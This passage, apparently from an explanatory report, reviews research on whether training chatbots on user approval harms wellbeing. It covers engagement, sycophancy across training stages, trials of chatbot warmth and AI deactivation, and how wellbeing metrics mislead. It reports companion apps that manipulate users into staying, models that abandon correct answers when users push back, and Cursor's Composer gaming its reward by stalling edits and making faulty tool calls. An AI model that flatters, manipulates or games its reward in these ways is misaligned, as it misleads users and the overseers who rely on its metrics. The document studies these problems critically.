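| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint kept people talking far longer than any other tactic, without making them more likely to want to quit. A company that tested all five tactics on both measures would keep the hint and drop the pleading.

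Differences in enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages people sent. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. A 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that curiosity has less effect on people who sense an intent to manipulate them. Optimising for engagement would therefore tend to favour tactics that people don't recognise as manipulative.

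The study doesn't establish whether the apps' developers designed these tactics or their models learned them. A developer could write instructions telling a character to keep users talking. Training on engagement could also produce the behaviour without anyone asking for it. A model might be imitating clingy characters from fiction, and on some apps users write the characters. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid these replies, but it doesn't explain why the other apps produce them.

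The experiments don't settle this either, because the researchers scripted the replies. They show that training on engagement would reward a system for resisting goodbyes, but not that any app developed the behaviour through such training. Meta's chatbot, trained on users' heart reactions, did the opposite and said goodbye too early.

A company could find out fairly easily whether engagement training makes its characters resist goodbyes. It could remove their written instructions and see whether the characters still resist. If they did, it could compare versions of the model from before and after engagement training, using the same characters. An outside researcher who can only send messages to the app can't run either test.

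### Evidence from newer models

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on training from human preferences. Two studies from late 2026 tested this by examining openly available models at successive stages of training. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and then train it on preferences between replies.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave three tests to three families of small models. The table shows the average percentage of sycophantic replies across the three families.

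| Test | Base model | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropping a correct answer when the user argues | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Validating the user in personal advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the sycophancy was already there before preference training started. Preference training increased it in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The biggest increase was in validation, when the models learned from example replies. Later training still mattered in some cases. In the OLMo 3 family, agreement with users' opinions rose by almost 14 points between learning from example replies and the final version.

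Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy start at different stages of training. The usual way of measuring sycophancy can make a model look less sycophantic when it has only become more confident. Suppose a model gives the right answer a 60% chance and a wrong one 20%, odds of three to one. If a user's claim makes the wrong answer five times as likely relative to the right one, the model switches. If further training raises the odds to 95 to one, the same claim only lowers them to 19 to one, and the model keeps its answer even though the user influences it just as much. Yao and colleagues therefore compared answers that models held with similar confidence.

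They found that base models already defer to claims in a question, and defer more to a professor than to an unreliable source. That is reasonable to learn from human writing, where professors are more often right about their subjects. But when a user objected without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answers, while every model with later training gave them up more often than its base model did. If the user named another answer, most of the models with later training abandoned answers they were sure of nearly as readily as ones they were unsure of. This looks more like a habit of giving in than a response to evidence.

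The studies seem to disagree about base models, but they used different tests. In Yang and colleagues' test, base models dropped correct answers 68% of the time. The test used arguments that escalated to citing sources, and another model judged the written answers. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and tested whether models caved in by raising a simple objection.

Both studies weaken the claim that training on approval is the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out an indirect role. The example replies that developers train on often come from older chatbots, and OpenAI describes using replies written by "humans or existing models". If training on user approval made an older chatbot flatter people, a newer one could learn to do the same by imitating its replies.

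The models in these studies also learned from collected preferences rather than their own users' live reactions. According to a summary on daily.dev, the AI coding company Cursor does train on live reactions, turning users' behaviour into rewards for its coding model, Composer, and releasing a new version every five hours. The share of Composer's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

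Composer also learned to game the reward. Part of the reward depended on its edits to users' code, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Composer had also learned to make faulty requests to its software tools, because the training didn't count these as failures.

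Cursor's case is the clearest evidence here that live feedback can both improve a product and lead it to game that feedback. Cursor caught the problem because it could count edits, but a company that makes AI companions has no equivalent way to see whether its users are calling their friends.

### An experiment that would settle it

Meta's test of hearts had most of the design that a decisive experiment needs, but it did not measure whether users would still approve if they knew more about how the chatbot had affected them.

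A new trial could train three versions of a chatbot, giving live user approval no weight, a low weight or a high weight, and randomly assign adult volunteers to use one for six months. Users would rate their conversations as usual. Each month, interviewers who didn't know which version a person was using would check how the chatbot's advice had turned out and how often the person had seen friends. They would then show the person this record and ask for a second, better-informed rating.

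If training on approval produces gaming, giving approval more weight should raise ordinary ratings and lower informed ones. If ratings are merely noisy, both should rise, but informed ratings should rise less. If satisfied users are usually right about what is good for them, both should rise by about the same amount.

One more version could separate tampering from ordinary proxy failure. It would learn from the ratings of people who read other users' conversations but never talk to the chatbot, so nothing it said could change how its raters judged later replies. If the version trained on its own users' ratings flattered or steered people in ways that this one didn't, influence over the people rating it would be a likely explanation. Users and outside readers may also have different tastes, so the researchers would first need to check that both groups rated the same conversations similarly.

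The hardest part would be finding harm to a small minority. If a version of the chatbot raised the chance of a bad outcome from 10% to 30% for only 2% of users, the rate across all users would rise from 10% to 10.4%. A trial would need about 90,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If researchers could identify the vulnerable users in advance, for example with a questionnaire about loneliness and dependence, they would need only about 60 in each group. They would have to stop the trial early if those users started to do badly.

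Researchers could also test for targeting without putting anyone at risk. Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbot two conversations that differed only in how dependent the user seemed, and compared its advice. A company could run the same check on every new version before release, using the kinds of personal details its chatbot remembers about real users.

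## Does feeling better track getting better?

Training on approval can teach a chatbot to please people even when this goes against their interests. Researchers have to follow real users to find out whether it leaves them worse off. They have run several randomised trials, lasting up to four weeks, and surveyed people who already use AI companions.

A chatbot can leave someone worse off even if their condition doesn't deteriorate. For example, a lonely person might score 50 on a loneliness scale in January, start using a chatbot and enjoy it, then answer the same questions in April.

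| What the chatbot did | April score with the chatbot | April score without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made the condition worse | 55 | 50 |
| Left the condition unchanged | 50 | 50 |
| Displaced something better | 50 | 45 |

In the last row, the person would have joined a choir if their evenings had been empty. They are no lonelier than in January, so they have no reason to blame the chatbot, but their score is five points worse than it would have been without it, just as in the first row. To detect that difference, researchers need to compare users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot, and most studies have no such group.

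### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. They call this behaviour *relationship-seeking*, and it includes joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through things, and gradually sharing "personal" details.

Written instructions can make a chatbot friendlier, but users can talk it out of them, and it is hard to ask for exactly half as much friendliness. The researchers used a *steering vector* instead. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained another list, $v$, that makes replies more relationship-seeking when added to the model's own list, $h$:

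$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, with doses from −1 to 1. In a check with 297 people, warmth rose steadily with the dose and the replies still made sense.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 others had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to a dose, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier chats. They didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence.

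People rated the chatbot out of 100 after every conversation. At first, they rated the warm versions (doses above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions had lost about 0.17 points per session, while the cold ones had gained 0.19. People found both equally helpful throughout.

Ratings from first conversations therefore overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. But a company that waited a month would still have chosen a warm version, because people still rated the warm versions higher.

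Users preferred a warmth dose of 0.5 to a dose of 1, perhaps because they found it off-putting when a machine claimed to have had a childhood. Commercial models have been moving towards the preferred dose. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model score the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as the researchers' own model at a dose of 0.28.

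Training on approval would produce this trend, but companies could also have made their models friendlier deliberately. The trend itself doesn't show that users are worse off.

### Growing attachment

Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and called this *separation distress*. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones, and it rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, faster with the warmer ones. Over the same month, people came to feel less understood by the chatbot, and this also happened faster with the warmer versions.

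At the end, 44% of participants gave up some of their own time to say goodbye to the chatbot. People who had used a warm version expressed about 6 points more interest in finding AI companionship in future. A single conversation with a warm version had no such effect a month later.

On average, participants found the warm versions less appealing over time but grew more attached to them. Research on brain stimulation has found a similar separation between wanting and liking. Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how each person's answers changed, using separation distress to measure wanting.

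| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted it more | 45% | 23% |
| Did not want it more | 14% | 18% |

The 23% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less would be a concern under the wireheading view, but chance alone would produce a group of about this size. People's answers vary randomly from week to week. If nothing else were going on, about a quarter of people would fall into each of the four groups defined by whether wanting and liking rose or fell.

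The difference between warm and cold versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into this group. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, one more in every 11 fell into it than among people who discussed politics with a cold version. One in 23 is about four percentage points, so most of the people in this group would probably have been in it with a cold chatbot too.

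The changes were also mild. The warm versions' engagement scores fell by about 3 points out of 100 over the month. Nobody in the trial developed a compulsion like that of the woman who turned the dial of her brain stimulator until her finger ulcerated. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose a daily routine and some sadness is normal.

### Better moods, but no better a month later

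Warm versions improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold versions did, though this advantage shrank over the month. If feeling better tracked getting better, the longer questionnaires people completed before and after the trial should have shown some benefit.

Warm versions of the AI did not clearly improve emotional or social health compared with cold ones. Kirk and colleagues combined the questions on anxiety, depression and general wellbeing into a score for emotional health, and those on loneliness and social ties into a score for social health. Emotional health was the same with both versions, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (the usual unit for how much people vary) either way. Social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher with the warm versions, which could easily be chance.

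Given these narrow margins, extra warmth over a month of short conversations is unlikely to have changed average emotional or social health by more than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. But everyone in this comparison had a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one helped.

The topic of conversation made a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group was 0.09 higher and the emotional group was about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but replaced more useful ones. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing the two trials, and it isn't obvious why discussing government policy with a chatbot would improve emotional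 health.

Personal advice also made little lasting difference to wellbeing in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions from it.

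Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored slightly lower on wellbeing than the hobby group. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared. (The paper's discussion describes a temporary *boost* to wellbeing. Both descriptions could be right if everyone felt better after chatting and the hobby group improved more.)

Here users' immediate mood was misleading in the other direction. Discussing a bad marriage is less pleasant than discussing fishing, so a company that measured mood right after the conversation would have rated the advice chatbot lower, although its users were no worse off weeks later.

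The advice would have looked excellent if the metric had compared people who followed it with people who didn't. Those who followed it improved more and, when asked whether it had made them feel better, rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale. A company could truthfully advertise that most users act on its advice and that those who do feel better. But people in the hobby group who followed suggestions reported just as much benefit. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and start to feel better.

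Neither trial had a group that went without AI for the whole period. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did compare a chatbot with another activity, randomly assigning 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. However, only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size would miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time.

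After one week and again after two, the Replika users felt more need for someone to talk to than the people playing word games. After the first week, they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, against 1.46 for the word-game players. The wireheading view predicts the opposite, that a soothing companion will dull the desire for company. The difference had gone by the end, so it may not mean much.

Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also believed it had done more good for their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. But seeing the chatbot as humanlike did not correlate significantly with scores on a separate scale of social health. Either that scale failed to capture a real benefit, or users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike overestimated how much it helped them.

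All these trials tested light use, mostly by people who had not been looking for a companion. Ten minutes every weekday for four weeks adds up to just over three hours. That doesn't require anyone to give up time with friends, so the trials can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot all evening.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers can take a chatbot away from people who already use it, rather than giving people one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

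Compared with the one-day group, the people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw other people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt they had more social support. The gap between the groups in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. The two-week group's working hours did not change significantly.

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If both groups' scores have the same spread, a randomly chosen person from the less lonely group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But the effect came from only two weeks, and it hadn't faded two weeks after people were free to use AI again. The difference was then 0.16 standard deviations, perhaps partly because the two-week group was still using AI less, according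 to self-reports.

Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. A company that judged its product by users' mood would have seen no sign that they were lonelier with the product than without it.

About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. When participants described their two weeks without AI, some mentioned asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues, which they had less reason to do when ChatGPT could answer their questions.

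This is the best evidence of displacement so far, but it doesn't specifically support the wireheading view. On that view, taking the chatbot away should bring back a low mood that drives people to seek company. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood, and the people who asked for recipes had a practical need for them. A tool can displace human contact by being useful, even if it doesn't soothe anyone.

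The result also counts against the prediction that satisfied users who lose an AI will have no more human company than before, but it was a weak test because these users had lost an assistant rather than a companion.

The trial had other weaknesses. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, that could account for part of the gap, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropout. Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone paid $80 to give up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more connected to other people and answer accordingly. But if expectations explained the whole difference, people would probably have reported better moods too.

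Heavier daily use did not change the effect on loneliness, but people with older accounts improved more. Perhaps people gradually stop asking one another for help as AI becomes part of their routine, although early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

### Are heavy users lonely because of the chatbot?

People who use chatbots heavily, or for companionship, are often lonelier than other users. It is harder to establish whether the chatbots caused this.

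The trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows the difficulty. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

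People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for initial differences. But people chose how long to use it. Someone going through a divorce might talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less, without either causing the other.

The randomised comparisons found only small effects. For a given amount of daily use, people assigned to a voice ended up slightly less lonely than people assigned to text, and people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. These results are less secure than they look because the expressive voice led people to use ChatGPT for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Groups matched on daily use are therefore no longer purely random.

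Loneliness and socialising also fell slightly across the whole trial. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain either change.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. Emotional conversations were rare, and even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group had them often. None of these trials was large enough to detect harm confined to so few people.

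Surveys of companion users reach more of the people who might be affected. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. About 12% said they used it mainly for companionship, and their wellbeing was lower than that of people who used it just as intensively for other reasons. Overall, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing, but this link didn't appear among the 237 users who shared their chat histories.

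Lonely people may be more likely to seek companions. This could produce a link between loneliness and companionship use even if a chatbot had no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, half of them lonely, suppose 20% of the lonely users and 5% of the others use the chatbot for companionship. Of those 125 people, 100 would be lonely, or 80%. Among the other 875, about 46% would be.

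Something like this was probably happening on Character.AI, because users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it mainly for companionship. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't establish cause. Stanford's own article, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, describes users with small social networks as feeling lonelier "after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but the survey questioned each person only once, so it could not have measured a change.

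A second survey of the same people can help, because a later problem can't have caused earlier chatbot use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them responded again about a year later. According to the paper's subtitle, sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction".

The direct evidence is weaker than that. After adjusting for people's initial wellbeing and their chatbot use a year later, initial use had no significant link with later wellbeing. The estimates were −0.03 or −0.04 standard deviations for all three measures of use: how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

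The subtitle relies on indirect links. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a link of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.02.

This account is consistent with the absence of a direct link, because if initial use does harm only by leading to continued use, taking continued use into account will remove the link. But the figures for chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing in the indirect path all come from the second survey. Someone whose relationship ended a month before that survey might be unhappy, see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers also didn't ask about time with others in the first survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen.

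Nearly 63% of the original participants did not take part again, mostly because they were no longer active on the website used to recruit them. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but could only account for differences they had measured.

### Which outcome the evidence supports

For people who use a chatbot for a few minutes a day, the evidence best supports no change in their condition. Warm versions improved mood but not emotional or social health, personal advice was no better than talk about hobbies, and Replika was not clearly better or worse than word games. This agrees with the earlier finding that a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while, but the relief doesn't build up over a week.

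The case for displacement is strongest for regular users of general assistants. Even there, Zhao and colleagues' trial can't fully distinguish displacement from worsening loneliness. ChatGPT may have kept its users from becoming less lonely, or it may have made them lonelier over several years, with giving it up beginning to reverse this. Users' reports of turning to relatives and colleagues fit either explanation.

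None of the trials shows that chatbots made an average user's mental health or loneliness worse than before. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, between 6% and 8% of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, but the rate was much the same among those who had only discussed hobbies. The clearest sign of harm is a difference in beliefs in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where people who used a warm version of the chatbot for a month scored about 5 points higher on belief that AI is really conscious than those who used a cold one. If that belief is false, the warm chatbot left people worse informed, even though they enjoyed its company more.

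None of these trials directly tested the group that matters most here, lonely people who talk to an AI companion every evening. Whether feeling better tracks getting better probably differs from person to person. benmtappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the harm a chatbot does depends on what it replaces.

### A trial with a waiting list

The best test would involve lonely adults who are about to sign up for a companion app. Researchers would give half of them access immediately and ask the rest to wait six months, which would show how loneliness changes without the app. If the chatbot makes people lonelier, the immediate group should get lonelier while the waiting group stays about the same. If it displaces something that would have made them less lonely, the immediate group should stay the same while the waiting group improves.

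A third group could have regular conversations with another person instead. This would show how far a companion falls short of human contact, but not whether it is better than what users would otherwise have done.

The trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. Adjusting for initial loneliness scores would cut this to about 800 if those scores correlated at 0.7 with later ones. The researchers should measure contact with friends from phone records, with permission, as well as by asking participants. They would also have to check whether people on the waiting list had signed up for another app, or had put off looking for company because they expected the companion to help.

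The same trial could test whether mood is a useful metric. Researchers could record how much each person's mood improved after conversations in the first month, then see whether those whose mood improved most were less lonely by the sixth month. If they weren't, a company would have little reason to treat a better mood after a chat as evidence that it was helping lonely people.

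## Can wellbeing be measured well enough to be a target?

If a better mood after a chat doesn't predict less loneliness months later, a company could train its chatbot on a measure closer to wellbeing instead of on mood. But philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is, and this affects which measure the company should choose and how that measure could mislead it.

### What there is to measure

In philosophy, a person's wellbeing is how well their life goes for them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces the standard division of theories to Derek Parfit, who in 1984 sorted them into hedonist, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories.

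For a hedonist, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Jeremy Bentham valued a pleasure by its duration and intensity. On this view, a lonely person's pleasant evening with a chatbot counts towards their wellbeing, and so does its effect on the rest of their day. Suppose the chatbot raises their mood by 3 points for two hours, but they feel half a point worse for the other 14 waking hours because they have fewer people to talk to. Added up hour by hour, they gain 6 points in the evening and lose 7 over the rest of the day, but a mood rating taken during the chat would record only the gain.

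On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Someone who wants friends wants the friends themselves, so a score based on feelings could be wrong even if it covered every hour. Counting satisfied desires can also mislead. Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for more every morning. Taking it would satisfy a desire each day, but that is hardly a reason to become addicted. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to what a person wants for their life as a whole. A count of return visits can't reflect that priority, because a compulsive visit adds as much to the count as a welcome one.

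People may also want the wrong things because they don't know the alternatives. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised to be a monk who could leave the monastery to work as a cook or a gardener, but stays because he has no idea what either life would be like. Some theorists respond that wellbeing depends on what a person would want if they were fully informed. A chatbot user who has never had a close friend may be in the monk's position. Showing users a record of how their social lives have changed before asking for a rating would make their answers better informed, but it couldn't teach this user what having a close friend is like.

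According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If these theories are right, a wellbeing score can be wrong because it omits one of these goods. A contented, well-informed user who wants no company except a chatbot would be doing well on hedonist and most desire theories, but would still lack friendship. Critics find objective-list theories élitist. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits only people who also enjoy or want it.

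### The experience machine

The best-known argument against caring only about feelings is the thought experiment in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could make people think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They wouldn't know they were in the tank. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do things and not just experience doing them.

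In a 1989 version, he added a case closer to chatbots. He argued that few of us would want our children to have happy lives that depended on deceptions they never detected, such as critics and friends who only pretended to admire their work. A chatbot that praises a bad novel gives the novelist this kind of satisfaction.

Most people share Nozick's reaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites two surveys in which 84% and 71% of people declined to plug in. But about a third of those who declined in the first survey seemed to reject the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. People also tend to prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been on the machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave, compared with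 only 13% when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison.

These results suggest that most people care about more than how they feel, but will give up some contact with reality if the alternative is bad enough. The results can't prove that people are right to care. Nozick's argument is about spending a whole life on the machine, and he allowed that its pleasures might be acceptable "in limited doses". Chatbot users normally know that they are talking to software, so an evening with one isn't the kind of deception he described, unless they wrongly come to believe that it cares about them.

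### What the questionnaires measure

Psychologists have developed questionnaires to measure many feelings that nobody can observe directly. Most are older than chatbots, and their designers did not expect anyone to train a machine to improve people's scores.

| Instrument | What it records | How a soothing product could improve the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Momentary mood rating | How the person feels now | Ask just after a pleasant chat |
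| WHO-5 | How often the person felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested over two weeks | Provide enjoyable evenings |
| PHQ-4 | How often anxiety or low mood bothered the person over two weeks | Distract the person from their worries |
| UCLA loneliness scale | How often the person feels short of company | Feel like company |
| Sentiment in chat text | How positive the person's messages are | Keep the conversation on cheerful subjects |

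A rating of present mood is the easiest to raise, since the company chooses when to ask. The longer questionnaires cover two weeks or ask how people generally feel, so one good conversation shouldn't affect the scores much, though a good conversation every evening could.

The World Health Organization (2024) publishes the WHO-5, on which people rate five statements from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). Adding the ratings and multiplying the total by 4 gives a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing and a need to check for a condition such as depression.

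None of the five statements mentions other people. Suppose a lonely person rates every statement at 2 ("less than half of the time"), which gives a score of 40. After two weeks of enjoyable evenings with a chatbot, and without seeing anybody, they rate three of the statements at 3, and their score rises to 52. They have passed the cut-off and gained more than the 10 points that *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction* treats as the threshold for a clinically relevant change. A hedonist would call this a real improvement, but someone who thinks friendship matters in itself would want to know more before agreeing.

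The WHO-5 is also better at describing groups than individuals. According to *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, it has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 83% for depression, so it flags 93% of people who are depressed and 17% of people who aren't. If 100 of every 1,000 users were depressed, it would correctly flag 93 of them and wrongly flag 153 others, so a chatbot that treated everyone with a low score as depressed would be wrong about most of them.

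Kroenke, Spitzer and colleagues, in *An ultra-brief screening scale for anxiety and depression*, tested the PHQ-4 with data from 2,149 patients at 15 American clinics. People answer two questions about anxiety and two about depression, each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). *Psychological Distress Mediates the Relationship* gives the standard bands, in which a total of 3 to 5 is mild distress and 6 to 8 is moderate. A high total is a reason to look further but, according to McGill University's *Anxiety & Depression (PHQ-4)*, it is not a diagnosis.

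A chatbot that takes someone's mind off their debts each evening might lower their answers on nervousness and uncontrollable worry from 2 to 1 each. If their total had been 6, it would fall to 4, and their distress would be rated mild instead of moderate, even as the debts grew. The score is more closely tied to the underlying problem when that problem is depression, because low mood and loss of interest are part of the illness, and relieving them at least partly treats it.

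*Impact of Loneliness and Social Support on Acute Health Service Use* lists the three questions in the short form of the UCLA loneliness scale. People report how often they feel that they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. All three questions are about feelings because loneliness is a feeling, which *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* quotes a definition of as the "unpleasant experience" of having relationships that are deficient in some important way. By this definition, someone who sees nobody and doesn't mind is isolated but not lonely. If a chatbot feels like a companion, its user can truthfully report hardly ever lacking companionship.

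Asking more questions about the same feeling doesn't solve this. The full UCLA scale has 20 items, and *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* notes that agreeing with nine of them indicates less loneliness. These reversed items help catch people who tick the same box all the way down, but they can't show whether relief came from friends or from a chatbot. The short form's scores already correlate at 0.82 with the full scale's, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*. A company that cares about isolation has to ask separately how many people its users have seen.

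Software can also estimate someone's mood from what they write, cheaply and without a questionnaire. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, warn that without proper validation such estimates are only weak approximations that hold in particular contexts. The chatbot also influences what the user writes. If it changes the subject whenever a user mentions a sister who no longer calls, the user's messages will become more cheerful even if their mood hasn't improved. Mitchell and colleagues recommend looking for trends across many sessions, which would help to identify someone whose dark thoughts are becoming more frequent, but not if the chatbot keeps steering them away from discussing those thoughts.

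### How scores can rise when nothing has improved

Even an honest answer to a good question can change its meaning over time, partly because people adapt. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people get used to improvements in their lives, so early gains in wellbeing may not last. Adaptation can also hide a loss, since someone who has been seeing less of their friends may feel it keenly in the second month and hardly at all in the twelfth. A company can therefore overstate the benefits of its product by measuring too early, or miss the harm by measuring too late.

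People may also change what they compare themselves with. Let $C$ be how much company a person has and $S$ how much they consider normal, both out of 10, and suppose they report a satisfaction of

$$R = 5 + C - S$$

In January, the person has 6 points of company and considers 6 normal, so they report a satisfaction of 5. By December they have only 4 points but now consider 3 normal, so they report 6. Their reported satisfaction has risen even though they have a third less company.

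A randomised comparison wouldn't correct for this if the chatbot caused the change in standards, because only its users' standards would have changed. Researchers could ask people in December to rate January again. By their new standard, this person would give January an 8 and December a 6, which would reveal the decline. But this relies on people remembering January accurately, and someone happy with their chatbot may remember January as worse than it was.

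Users may also give answers they think will please the chatbot. If a companion chatbot asks whether its user has felt less lonely since they met, a user who considers it a friend will find it hard to say no. A separate organisation could ask instead, at a time the chatbot can't predict. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently.

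The average can also improve because unhappy users leave. Suppose 1,000 users have an average WHO-5 score of 50, and 100 of them, whose average is 20, delete the app. The average among the remaining 900 is 53.3, although nobody feels better. To avoid this, a company would have to keep following up with everyone who started using the app, including people who left angry or ended up in hospital, who are the least likely to reply.

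### What happened when platforms tried

Social media companies have already tried to optimise for something better than engagement. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post giving its author's own views, reconstructs the best-documented case. In late 2017, Facebook cited research suggesting that people benefit from interacting with others on social media but may feel worse after scrolling passively. Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of the company's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Facebook surveyed a panel of thousands about what they had found meaningful, used the answers to train a model to predict such interactions, and ranked posts partly by its predictions.

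Facebook replaced wellbeing with meaningful interactions, then the interactions with survey answers, and then the answers with predictions of them, each time choosing something easier to measure. If each of these correlated at 0.7 with the one before, and their errors were unrelated, the predictions would correlate with wellbeing at only about 0.34, even before anyone tried to score well on them.

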